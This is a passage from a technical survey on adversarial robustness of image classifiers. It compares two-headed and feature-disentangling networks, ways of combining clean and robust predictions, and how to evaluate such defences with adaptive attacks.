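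The full method combines weaker attacks on boundary images with a consistency penalty. Compared with adversarial training, it raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. These gains are modest, but the weaker attacks would be easy to try in the adversarial loss of a two-headed network.

All these experiments used networks with one output layer, so the clean and adversarial losses shared every weight and their gradients could conflict. Separate heads should reduce this conflict. Computing both gradients at intervals during training and recording the cosine between them in each shared layer would show how much conflict remains.

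### Adversarial Asymmetric Training

Low conflict still does not push the clean head to drop robust features. Adversarial Asymmetric Training (AAT), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this by changing the labels.

Its network is roughly a two-headed network in reverse. Two complete encoders read the image, and one small classifier reads what they produce. The robust encoder returns a list of numbers $z_r$, and the non-robust encoder returns a list $z_n$ of the same length. The classifier *f* makes three predictions, replacing a list with zeros to leave it out:

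- the combined route, $h_s(x) = f([z_r, z_n])$
- the robust route, $h_r(x) = f([z_r, 0])$
- the non-robust route, $h_n(x) = f([0, z_n])$

The classifier's first layer is linear, so it has separate weights for each of the two lists. The routes share only that layer's offsets and the final layer. Because there is no shared backbone, the design avoids most of the conflict described above, but it nearly doubles the size of the network.

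If every route simply learned the true label of clean images, the two encoders would have identical tasks and nothing would separate them. Wang and colleagues tried this and found no separation. AAT breaks the symmetry with attacked images. Suppose the training image is a photograph of a cat:

1. All three routes receive the clean photograph with the label "cat".
2. PGD-10 perturbs the photograph, within a budget of 8/255, to mislead the combined route. Suppose that route now predicts "dog". (If the attack fails, training skips the next two steps.)
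3. The robust route receives the perturbed photograph with the label "cat".
4. The non-robust route receives the same perturbed photograph with the label "dog".

Writing $x'$ for the perturbed image, *y* for the true label and $\hat{y}$ for the class that the attack produced, the whole loss is

$$L_{\text{AAT}} = \ell(h_s(x), y) + \ell(h_r(x), y) + \ell(h_n(x), y) + \ell(h_r(x'), y) + \ell(h_n(x'), \hat{y})$$

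The reasoning is that the perturbation is too small to change the cat's robust features, so whatever now indicates "dog" must be non-robust. A non-robust route that relied on the animal's overall shape would match the label on the clean photograph but not on the perturbed one. AAT is similar to Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, but it relabels images throughout training and keeps the correctly labelled originals alongside them.

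In the worked example, this removes the benefit of using $x_1$ in the clean head. The sign of $x_1$ matches the assigned label 90% of the time on clean inputs, but only 10% of the time on attacked inputs, where the label is reversed. Over an equal mix of the two, it matches half the time, which is no better than chance, so the best rule based on a weighted sum of $x_1$ and *m* is close to sign(*m*).

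However, keeping $x_1$ barely lowers accuracy: sign(*m*) matches the assigned labels on 99.9% of the mix, and sign($x_1 + 10m$) matches them on 99.7%. A route that still uses the robust feature, but gives it less weight than the fragile ones, can therefore satisfy the loss almost perfectly.

A second version, AAT++, runs two more attacks on each image. One targets the robust route, which must still answer "cat". The other targets the non-robust route, and if it succeeds in producing "frog", say, the route then learns "frog" as the label for that image:

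$$L_{\text{AAT++}} = L_{\text{AAT}} + \ell(h_r(x'_r), y) + \ell(h_n(x'_n), \hat{y}_n)$$

Here $x'_r$ and $x'_n$ are the images from the two new attacks, and $\hat{y}_n$ is the wrong class that the second attack produced. The first new term is ordinary adversarial training. The second new term is unusual because it trains a route to be more easily fooled.

Wang and colleagues compared both versions with a pair of separately trained networks, one standard and one co-trained on clean and attacked images. They also trained the two routes on the altered CIFAR-10 images that Ilyas and colleagues had made. The table gives the results for WideResNet-34 encoders on CIFAR-10. Each attack targets the route whose accuracy it measures, using PGD with 20 steps, and the gap is the robust route's accuracy minus the non-robust route's:

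| Training | Clean: combined / robust / non-robust | ℓ2, 0.3: robust / non-robust | Gap | ℓ∞, 8/255: robust / non-robust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate networks | – / 90.0% / 95.1% | 84.0% / 33.8% | 50.2 | 39.9% / 0.0% | 39.9 |
| Altered images | 86.8% / 79.9% / 81.9% | 39.3% / 2.3% | 37.0 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0 |
| AAT | 95.2% / 91.1% / 94.7% | 81.7% / 25.0% | 56.7 | 21.7% / 0.0% | 21.7 |
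| AAT++ | 94.1% / 88.7% / 93.7% | 82.5% / 5.3% | 77.2 | 39.9% / 0.0% | 39.9 |

Using both representations, AAT matches the standard network's clean accuracy, and AAT++ comes within one percentage point of it. However, when the ℓ∞ attack targeted this combined route, accuracy fell to 0.0% for AAT and 9.8% for AAT++.

The combined route of AAT++ is only 0.4 points more accurate on clean images than the non-robust route. Combining the two representations might have helped more if they held quite different information about the label. The gain may be small because the non-robust encoder already captures much of the robust encoder's information, or because non-robust features are nearly sufficient for CIFAR-10 by themselves, and the accuracies don't show which.

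### What the accuracy gap can prove

Wang and colleagues measure disentanglement by the gap in accuracy between the robust and non-robust routes. Under the ℓ∞ attack, AAT++ does no better on this measure than two separate networks. The non-robust route has zero accuracy in both cases, so the gap equals the robust route's accuracy and doesn't reflect any difference in what the non-robust routes use.

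Under the ℓ2 attack, the accuracy gap between the robust and non-robust routes is 27 points larger with AAT++. All of the increase comes from the non-robust route, whose accuracy falls from 33.8% to 5.3%; the robust route is slightly less accurate than its counterpart. AAT++ therefore made the non-robust route more fragile, which its extra loss term rewards. Because a route can become more fragile by giving more weight to fragile features while keeping all its robust ones, the gap is a fair check that training achieved its aim but not independent evidence that the two encoders carry different features.

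AAT++'s lead may also depend on a weak attack. Ilyas and colleagues' standard network had 4.49% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, whereas the standard network here had 33.8% at the larger budget of 0.3. The networks differ in architecture, but such a large difference suggests that the ℓ2 attack here missed many successful perturbations. If a better attack lowered the standard network's accuracy to 5.3% and left the other figures unchanged, the separate networks would have a gap of 78.7 points, larger than AAT++'s.

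The robust accuracies also need checking. The robust route of AAT++ is trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, as in co-training, and Wang and colleagues tested it with PGD but not AutoAttack. PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of Zhang and colleagues' co-trained ResNet-18. If it similarly overestimated robustness here, the 39.9-point gaps would shrink sharply, perhaps by different amounts for the two methods.

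With a smaller encoder, PreAct-ResNet-18, the ranking of the two versions under the ℓ2 attack reverses. The gap is 57.8 points for AAT and 52.8 for AAT++, compared with 46.4 for separate networks, so the extra term for the non-robust route does not always make that route more fragile.

Training can produce a large gap in robustness between two sets of features while pulling them together. The full method of Waseda and colleagues trains a network's features for an attacked image to predict its features for the clean original. The network uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image but shares every other layer. On CIFAR-10, the trained ResNet-18 had 52.13% accuracy under PGD-20 with the normalisation layers for attacked images and 1.98% with those for clean images.

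As further evidence, Wang and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted an image until an encoder gave it the same representation as a chosen photograph. Images made to match the robust representation were recognisable, and those made to match the non-robust one looked like noise. This confirms that the non-robust encoder responds to patterns people cannot see. It doesn't show that the encoder ignores visible shapes, because the search can match a fragile encoder's representation using invisible patterns alone.

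AAT's labels would be easy to use in a two-headed network. The adversarial head would learn the true label of each attacked image, and the clean head would learn the attacker's label. The shared layers would have to pass on both the object's shape and the perturbation, which is harder than using a separate encoder for each. The clean head would also have to be described differently, since it would train on attacked images with false labels.

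### Splitting features inside one network

Several methods share the early layers, as a two-headed network does, and then split the features into robust and non-robust parts. They train the non-robust part to do different things, so they define "non-robust" differently.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) pass the output of one encoder to two branches. The first learns to classify clean and attacked images correctly, and the second learns to tell clean images from attacked ones. Further losses train the first branch to remove signs of whether an image was attacked, and the second to produce features that leave a classifier uncertain about the class. Training also reduces the mutual information between the branches (how much one reveals about the other), which a small network estimates. Finally, a decoder must rebuild the encoder's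 output from both branches, to limit how much information they discard.

These losses separate information about the class from information about the perturbation, rather than robust features from non-robust ones. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe do not belong in the perturbation branch, because they predict the class, or in the class branch, because an attack can flip them. A clean head attached to the perturbation branch would have little information for predicting the class.

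*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses three branches. The robust branch learns the true label for clean and attacked images, with a penalty on the angle between its features for the two. The non-robust branch learns the true label for clean images, but on attacked images its encoder is updated to raise the loss, so the branch learns to misclassify them. The third branch learns to tell clean images from attacked ones. AAT has a stricter requirement for its non-robust route, which must predict the class that the attacker produced, whereas the non-robust branch here can predict any wrong class.

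This method also includes a decoder and a penalty meant to keep the three branches independent. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of branches. This is a doubtful way to enforce independence because the divergence, unlike mutual information, does not measure whether one branch's output helps to predict another's for the same image.

*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) splits the activations of a single layer. A small network scores each unit's robustness and turns the scores into a mask with values close to 0 or 1. Multiplying the activations by the mask gives the robust part, and the remainder is the non-robust part. An auxiliary classifier learns to predict the true label from the robust part and the most likely wrong label from the non-robust part. A second small network adjusts the non-robust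 part so that it also supports the true label, and the later layers receive the sum of the robust part and the adjusted non-robust part.

| Method | Non-robust part learns to predict | What else enforces the split | Tests of the split itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | True label if clean, attacker's label if attacked | Separate encoders | Accuracy of each route, images rebuilt from each representation |
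| Yang and colleagues | Whether the image is clean or attacked | Mutual information penalty, uncertainty about the class | Swapping parts between images (MNIST), plots |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues | True label if clean, any other label if attacked | Divergence penalty, third branch for signs of an attack | Plots |
| Kim and colleagues | Likeliest wrong label | Mask over units | Accuracy of each part, nearest neighbours |

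All three shared-encoder methods report better robustness than the adversarial training they build on. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Deng and colleagues reached 53.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 52.70% for TRADES. Kim and colleagues raised the AutoAttack accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 44.11% to 46.41%, although its clean accuracy fell from 85.02% to 81.46%. Yang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, but reached 52.32% under 40-step PGD, against 50.91% for TRADES. Extra layers and losses can improve robustness for many reasons, so these gains are weak evidence that the features have separated.

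Wang, Deng and colleagues plotted the features of clean and attacked frog images in two dimensions. The robust features of the two groups overlapped, and the non-robust features formed separate clusters. The plots add little information because their training losses reward exactly this arrangement. They report no accuracy for the non-robust branch, so it is unclear how well it predicts the class of a clean image or how often an attack fools it. The third branch distinguished clean from attacked images almost perfectly, but they describe no attack designed to evade it.

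Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test on MNIST. They split a clean image and its attacked version into the two parts, recombined the parts in all four ways, and gave the results to a standard classifier fine-tuned on such mixtures. With both parts from the clean image, accuracy was 99.31%. Replacing the class part with the attacked version lowered it only to 99.02%, while replacing the other part lowered it to 95.82%. Most of the damage from the attack is therefore in the other part, as intended. But the result is also evidence that the split is incomplete, because replacing a part with no class information should not lower accuracy by 3.5 points. MNIST is also an easy case, where the full attack lowered this classifier's accuracy by only 4.3 points.

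Kim and colleagues passed each part of the features alone through the rest of the network and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The robust part reached 45.82% and the non-robust part 28.39%, so the mask sorts units by robustness to some extent. The separation seems incomplete, though, because a part made only of non-robust features should score no better than the 10% expected from guessing, and a successful attack should push it lower still.

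Kim and colleagues found similar evidence when they classified attacked images by a vote of the five clean images with the nearest features. The vote was correct 66.21% of the time using the robust part of the features and 54.69% using the non-robust part. The units that the mask had rejected therefore still held much of the information that identifies an attacked image's true class.

Adjusting the non-robust part raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.39% to 44.52%, almost as high as the robust part's. The adjustment takes the rejected activations as input, so they may contain nearly as much robust information as the ones the mask kept, but in a form that the later layers could not use directly. The mask could also have contributed, because the scoring network computes it from all the activations and its pattern may carry information about the class. Repeating the test with the same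 fixed mask for every image would control for this.

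## Combining the heads and measuring accuracy under attack

Most users of a two-headed network need a single answer for each image. The simplest solution is a manual switch that lets the user pick the clean head when attacks are unlikely and the adversarial head otherwise. Some networks also allow settings in between. Each setting has its own robust accuracy, and the clean setting gives almost no protection against attacks.

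An automatic rule can average the heads' class probabilities, merge their scores with a small trained network, as Jiang and colleagues did, or use whichever head is more confident. It can also decline to answer when the heads disagree. All these rules depend on the image, so an attacker who changes the image can also influence them.

### What a selector could gain and lose

On CIFAR-10, Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues' dual-normalisation network had 94.91% clean accuracy and 0.10% accuracy under AutoAttack in its clean mode, and 82.77% and 46.19% in its adversarial mode. If the two modes were separate heads, a perfect selector would send every clean image to the clean head and every attacked image to the adversarial head, giving 94.91% clean accuracy and 46.19% robust accuracy.

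Now suppose the selector sends 10% of clean images to the adversarial head, and an attacker can get half of the attacked images sent to the clean head:

$$\text{clean: } 0.9\times 94.91 + 0.1\times 82.77 \approx 93.7\% \qquad \text{attacked: } 0.5\times 46.19 + 0.5\times 0.10 \approx 23.1\%$$

This calculation assumes that the selector's choice of head for an image is independent of whether each head would classify it correctly. It also assumes that a perturbation can mislead the selector and still fool the clean head as often as an attack on that head alone would.

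Independence is unlikely under attack, because an attacker gains nothing by redirecting an image that the adversarial head already gets wrong and would concentrate on the 46.19% that it gets right. If the redirected half included all of those images, robust accuracy would be almost zero. Clean accuracy could also be lower than the estimate. It would be 84.9% if the adversarial head got every misdirected image wrong and the clean head would have got them all right.

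A perfect selector is implausible in any case, because it would also be a perfect detector of attacks. By Tramèr's theorem, one could turn such a detector and this clean head into a very slow classifier with 94.91% robust accuracy at 4/255, whereas Hou and Liu's specialist for that budget had 56.07% under AutoAttack.

### Averaging the probabilities

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the class probabilities of a standard classifier *g* and a robust classifier *h*. The mixture's probability for class *i* is

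$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

The robust classifier's weight, α, has to be at least one half. An attacked standard classifier can put nearly all its probability on a wrong class, and with a smaller α it would outweigh even a fully confident robust classifier.

With a larger α, the mixture can keep some of the robust classifier's robustness. A classifier's margin is the gap between its highest and second-highest probabilities. If the robust classifier stays correct with a margin of at least (1 − α)/α for every perturbation within the budget, none of those perturbations can change the mixture's answer. This is because the standard classifier can put a wrong class ahead by at most 1 − α, while the robust classifier puts the right class ahead by at least α times its margin. The required margin is 0.67 when α is 0.6, and 0.25 when α is 0.8.

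Averaging therefore works best when the robust classifier is confident in its correct answers under attack and unsure of its mistakes on clean images. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) reports this pattern for one robust classifier, whose average margin was 0.77 on attacked images it classified correctly and 0.43 on clean images it got wrong. At an α of 0.6, 0.77 is above the required margin and 0.43 is below it, so the standard classifier could correct many of the clean mistakes.

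*MixedNUTS* widens this difference by transforming the robust classifier's scores so that large margins grow and small ones shrink. It also rounds the standard classifier's probabilities to 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. The mixture then selects the standard classifier's answer unless the robust classifier gives its own answer a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. The tests used AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the mixture. Bai and colleagues point out that users can also change α without retraining.

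These mixtures use two complete networks, so heads on a shared backbone may not have the same pattern of confidence. Before choosing α, a builder should measure the adversarial head's margins on the attacked images it gets right and the clean images it gets wrong.

### Weighting by confidence

A rule can also let every classifier's own confidence determine its weight. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, do this in a system called ZePAD. Its adversarial branch contains two public pre-trained encoders, which they fine-tuned on attacked images. Its clean branch contains one encoder trained only on clean images. Each encoder has its own classification head. If *m* is a head's highest class probability, its confidence is

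$$c = m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

ZePAD divides each *c* by the sum of all three to get the weights, then uses them to average the heads' probabilities. A head with *m* = 0.9 gets 3.7 times the weight of one with *m* = 0.6.

Lei and colleagues tested encoders from 11 pre-training methods. When pre-training, fine-tuning and testing all used CIFAR-10, ZePAD averaged 93.57% accuracy on clean images and 78.27% on attacked ones, compared with 93.34% and 22.41% for the undefended encoders. Clean accuracy fell for four of the 11 encoders, by up to 3.83 points, so the "zero sacrifice" in the title holds on average but not for every encoder.

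The attacker in these tests was much weaker than the one AutoAttack simulates. The attack, AdvEncoder, used one public encoder to create perturbations of up to 10/255 without knowledge of the final task. In a harder test, which Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knew both public encoders but had no access to the clean branch. Neither test included the weighting rule in the attack.

ZePAD's rule relies on the clean branch becoming less confident on attacked images. However, Bai, Zhou and colleagues report that standard classifiers under attack often make wrong predictions with margins close to 1. The two findings are compatible because ZePAD's attacker never targeted the clean branch.

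Suppose an attacker did target the clean branch, and it gave a wrong class a probability of 0.99 while both adversarial heads gave the right class 0.6. The clean branch would receive 73% of the weight, and the wrong class would win by at least 0.72 to 0.17. A plain average would give the right class 0.40 and the wrong class at least 0.33, depending on how much probability the adversarial heads gave it. Confidence weighting could therefore be less robust than a plain average.

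In the published comparison, weighting the heads by confidence instead of averaging them equally raised accuracy on attacked images from 75.84% to 77.74% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The attacks did not take the weighting into account. In another test, adding the clean branch raised accuracy under attack from 72.47% to 74.71%. A branch without adversarial training would probably have lowered accuracy if the attack had targeted that branch.

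### Splitting every class in two

*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) combines clean and adversarial predictions in a single output layer. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the network has 20 outputs. A clean photograph of a cat is labelled "cat", and an attacked one is labelled "adversarial cat". During training, PGD pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong output. At test time, the network takes the higher of the two probabilities for each original class and predicts the class with the highest result.

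This is close to two linear heads on a fully shared backbone, where the more confident head gives the answer. But here the probabilities of all 20 outputs must sum to 1, so training also teaches the network to tell clean images from attacked ones. In a plot of the network's outputs, the two kinds of image hardly mixed.

These are the results at 8/255, where the attacker knew the network's weights and the rule for combining outputs. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers:

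| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, split classes | 95.01% | 54.61% | 40.08% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 55.56% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 95.43% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, split classes | 75.18% | 27.22% | 18.17% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 58.24% | 29.70% | 24.90% |
| CIFAR-100, standard training | 79.30% | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN, split classes | 96.86% | 49.31% | 40.49% |
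| SVHN, TRADES | 90.35% | 54.13% | 49.50% |
| SVHN, standard training | 96.85% | 0% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, class splitting nearly matches the clean accuracy of standard training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 13 points lower than that of TRADES. Raising the weight on the adversarial classes increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy. A weight of 8 instead of 1 gave 92.56% clean accuracy and 45.91% under AutoAttack, and a weight of 0.1 gave 96.81% and 18.40%.

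Levi and Kontorovich also measured how the attacker's knowledge affects robust accuracy. With AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 50.31% when the attacker knew the weights but ignored the combination rule, 47.82% when the attacker had to guess the rule, and 40.08% when the attacker knew it. An evaluation using only attacks that ignored the rule would have overstated robustness by about ten points.

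They consider the fully informed attacker the least realistic, but rightly use that attacker for their main results, because there are only a few obvious ways to combine pairs of outputs and an attacker can try them all. Switching to the sum or mean of each pair doesn't help much when the attacker knows about the change. It changed robust accuracy by less than 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and lowered it by more than four points on SVHN.

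Accuracy is 14.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for class splitting, and 2.5 points lower for TRADES. Levi and Kontorovich suggest that the adversarial classes are tuned to PGD, because PGD generated their training images. If so, the network may partly be recognising PGD's perturbations, and images from other attacks may not resemble those in the adversarial classes.

### Flagging disagreement

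When a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the system can flag images on which the heads disagree, as Wang and colleagues do. With the two heads in the selector example, this rule would flag between 12.1% and 22.3% of clean images. The heads' clean accuracies differ by 12.1 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least that share of images. They can disagree only when at least one is wrong, which happens on at most 22.3% of images.

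A threshold on a confidence score gives more control over false alarms. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) pair a fixed classifier with a second network, the verifier. The system flags an image if the verifier's probability for the classifier's chosen class falls below a threshold. They set the thresholds to flag about 5% of clean images. They train the verifier on attacks designed to mislead both networks, then test it with attacks designed to account for its score.

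On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier missed 57% of the attacked images that fooled the classifier. Detectors that use only the classifier's confidence missed about 99% when attacked in the same way. Most of this improvement came from training against attacks on the verifier. In a separate comparison, leaving out that training raised the share of missed attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%.

Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0, the verifier missed 96%. This result reflects a stronger attack as well as an unfamiliar one, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only 1.74.

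ZePAD can also flag attacks by checking whether the adversarial branch's confidence exceeds the clean branch's by at least 0.1. Its detection accuracy averaged 82.52% on CIFAR-10 and 63.91% on SVHN. Those attacks were not designed to avoid detection, so the figures cannot be compared with the verifier's.

### Attacking the whole system

Anyone reporting robust accuracy for a multi-head network should state which output the attacker targeted. Attacking the clean head and then testing the adversarial head on the resulting images measures how well attacks transfer between the heads. This can help compare their features, but it doesn't measure the adversarial head's robustness. An evaluator should attack each head directly, then attack the combined system end to end.

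Measuring the combined system's robust accuracy requires attacking the whole system, because the heads' individual results are not enough to determine it. If a selector chooses one head's answer for each image, the combination is certain to be robust only on images for which no attack fools either head. With a clean head at 0.10% robust accuracy, that covers at most 0.10% of images. The combined robust accuracy could be much higher.

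For a selector that sends each image to one head, the evaluator can run two attacks:

1. Search for a perturbation that sends the image to the clean head and makes that head wrong.
2. Search for a perturbation that sends the image to the adversarial head and makes that head wrong.

An image should count as robust only if both attacks fail. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) applies the same principle to a classifier that can decline to answer, and counts an image as broken if any of several attacks succeeds, including some aimed at the rejection rule.

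Sharp selection rules make these searches harder because the choice of head switches abruptly, which leaves no gradient for the attack to follow. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) tests a classifier that routes images between components, using an attack that keeps each image's initial route fixed. It states that the attack is not fully adaptive, since a changed image may take a different route. It suggests either replacing the sharp rule with a smooth one during the attack, or keeping the sharp rule for predictions and using a smooth approximation only to compute gradients.

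In *Divided We Fall* (2025), a smooth gate weights the predictions of several networks, so the attack can follow gradients through the gate and the networks together.

AutoAttack is a useful minimum test, but it should be run on the final output with the combination rule included, alongside an attack designed for that rule. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls defending against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Combined defences also need to be tested with adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences were not significantly more robust than their components against attacks designed for the combination.

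### When gradients mislead the attack

PGD can succeed only if the gradient leads it towards a misclassified input. Gradient masking occurs when such inputs exist within the perturbation budget but the gradient gives little useful information about where they are. Randomness, sharp selection rules and extremely confident predictions can all cause masking. PGD then fails, and the network appears robust when it isn't.

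Gradients can also mislead an attack when they are unbalanced. An attack can raise a wrong class's score or lower the right class's score, and PGD often follows the sum of the two gradients. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a single-number input that starts at 0 and that the attacker can move by up to 2. Moving it up lowers the right class's score steeply at first, but never far enough to change the prediction. Moving it down raises the wrong class's score and eventually changes the prediction. At 0, the gradient of the right class's score is larger, so PGD moves the input up and fails.

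Their attack first targets one score at a time, then switches to the usual combined loss. For 6 of 17 defences, it brought robust accuracy more than two points lower than the best existing single attack did. Two heads could have a similar imbalance if one head's scores change much faster with the pixels and dominate the combined gradient. Attacking the heads one at a time before attacking the combined output would be a sensible precaution.

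A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how large the error can be. It attaches linear classifiers to several layers of one network and combines their scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the classifiers. It returns the third-highest result for each class. For a given image, a class's final score therefore depends on only a few of the classifiers' scores, and the gradient carries no information about the others. The defence also adds random noise to the image.

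Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code, without adversarial training. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
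| PGD against a version that averages the scores, tested on the real system | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image from this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while creating the attack caused the largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The resulting images still fooled the system when it used CrossMax, which confirms that CrossMax had been hiding mistakes from the attack more than preventing them. AutoAttack missed most of this problem, although it had exposed a weakness that PGD missed in Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues' co-trained network.

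A simple check could have revealed that the original evaluation was too weak. It involves retraining the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget, then running the same attack. The attack should then always succeed, but on this defence it succeeded only 60% of the time.

Attacks can also contain errors. An earlier version of the evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output, so the total change could be many times the budget. To prevent this, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues recommend saving the attacked images and using a separate program to test them on the original defence. That program can also confirm that every image is within the budget.

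## Tests of whether the heads rely on different features

Reliable measurements of robust accuracy show only that two heads differ in robustness, which is the weakest of the four senses of separation. Six further tests can help show whether the heads also use different features, by comparing two hypotheses. Under separation, the clean head relies on non-robust features that the adversarial head does not use, so deleting those features from the backbone would not harm the adversarial head. Under entanglement, both heads depend on the same patterns or units and differ mainly in how they weight them.

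| Test | Expected under separation | Expected under entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack one head and score every head | An attack on the clean head harms the adversarial head no more than random noise does | It harms the adversarial head nearly as much as a direct attack does |
| 2. Remove what the clean head uses | The adversarial head's predictions hardly change | They change, on clean images, attacked images or both |
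| 3. Fit new heads to frozen backbones | A new adversarial head finds robust features in a clean-trained backbone | It stays fragile, because every useful direction carries something fragile |
| 4. Train new networks on images altered with each head | The two sets of images teach different features | They teach much the same mixture |
| 5. Compare sensitivity to small changes | Each head responds to changes that the other ignores | Both respond to the same changes, by different amounts |
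| 6. Compare visualisations | Only the adversarial head's images are recognisable | The heads' images have patterns in common |

No published study appears to have run all six tests on one two-headed network. Most available results come from single-headed networks and are useful mainly for showing what each test can and cannot detect.

### Two controls

Two heads can differ for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as their random starting weights. Training a second clean head on the same backbone with a different seed shows how large these differences are. They will probably be small for linear heads and larger for heads with many private layers. A difference between the clean head and the adversarial head is evidence of separation only if it clearly exceeds the difference between the two clean heads.

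The other control is a pair of independent networks with the same architecture, one trained on clean images and one on adversarial images. They share no weights, so any overlap in their features comes from the data and the architecture. Comparing this pair with the two heads shows how much overlap the shared backbone adds. Wang and colleagues' two encoders had a larger gap in robust accuracy than two separate networks did, so the pair does not set an upper limit on separation.

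Every test should include both controls, with several seeds for each.

### Attacking one head and scoring every head

The tester attacks each head in turn, saves the perturbed images, and measures every head's accuracy on them. The results form a matrix with a row for each attack and a column for each head. Two more rows, for clean images and for images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to the attack.

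In the worked example, an attacker who may shift each feature by 0.6 will shift only the features that the target head uses, so the attack reveals which features those are. An attack on sign(*m*) changes the 100 weak features, and an attack on sign($x_1$) changes $x_1$. Attacks on sign($x_1 + 10m$) and sign($x_1 + m$) make the same changes to all 101 features.

| Attack made against | Separate pair: sign(*m*) | Separate pair: sign($x_1$) | Shared pair: sign($x_1 + 10m$) | Shared pair: sign($x_1 + m$) |
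|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9% | 90% | 99.8% | 90% |
| Clean head (the first of each pair) | 0.1% | 90% | 0.4% | 76% |
| Adversarial head (the second of each pair) | 99.9% | 90% | 0.4% | 76% |

In the shared pair, the adversarial head keeps 76% accuracy when the attack targets the clean head, and a direct attack lowers its accuracy no further. The 76% therefore doesn't show that the adversarial head resists attacks on the clean head better than attacks on itself. Each head's accuracy under a cross-attack should be compared with its accuracy under a direct attack.

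An ℓ∞ attack can exaggerate the overlap because it usually moves each pixel value by the full budget, even if the head hardly depends on that value. In sign($x_1 + m$), each weak feature has only a hundredth of the weight of $x_1$, yet the attack shifts it by as much as $x_1$. An ℓ2 attack makes larger changes to the values the head depends on more, so it is worth computing the matrix with both attacks.

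Attacks can also fail to transfer between heads that use the same features, because an attack may exploit weaknesses specific to one head's weights. The second clean head helps to detect this. If attacks on one clean head hardly affect the other, low transfer to the adversarial head is little evidence that the clean and adversarial heads use different features.

### Removing what one head uses

For a linear head, the tester can calculate exactly which directions to remove from the features. The head's prediction depends only on the differences between the classes' weights, and with ten classes these differences span at most nine directions. A ResNet-18 has 512 final features, so most directions remain. Once the tester removes all nine directions from each image's features, the clean head predicts the same class for every image. The tester then compares the adversarial head's predictions before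 and after the removal, on clean images and on images from a new attack. As a control, the tester instead removes nine random directions in which the features vary by a similar amount.

This removal may be too broad. A clean head probably also uses robust features, so deleting everything it uses could harm the adversarial head even if the non-robust features are separate. A narrower version removes only the directions along which an attack on the clean head moves the features furthest.

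The test can also miss shared features if each head has its own copy of the same robust feature, because removing one copy does not affect the other head.

Another approach is to sort individual units by how much noise they tolerate. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, did this in the last convolutional layer of adversarially trained networks. For each image, they added random noise to every unit and adjusted the amounts to minimise

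$$\text{classification loss} + \beta \sum_k \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{s_k^2}{\sigma_k^2} + \log\frac{\sigma_k^2}{s_k^2} - 1\right]$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the noise added to unit *k* and $s_k$ is that unit's natural variation. The threshold is the largest natural variance of any unit in the layer. Units whose noise variance $\sigma_k^2$ exceeds it count as robust, and the rest count as non-robust. Kim, Lee and Ro then set one group to zero and passed the other through the rest of the network. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255:

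| Images | All units | Robust units only | Non-robust units only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.56% | 98.66% | 44.67% |
| PGD | 51.63% | 96.61% | 29.44% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 45.47% | 97.74% | 17.28% |

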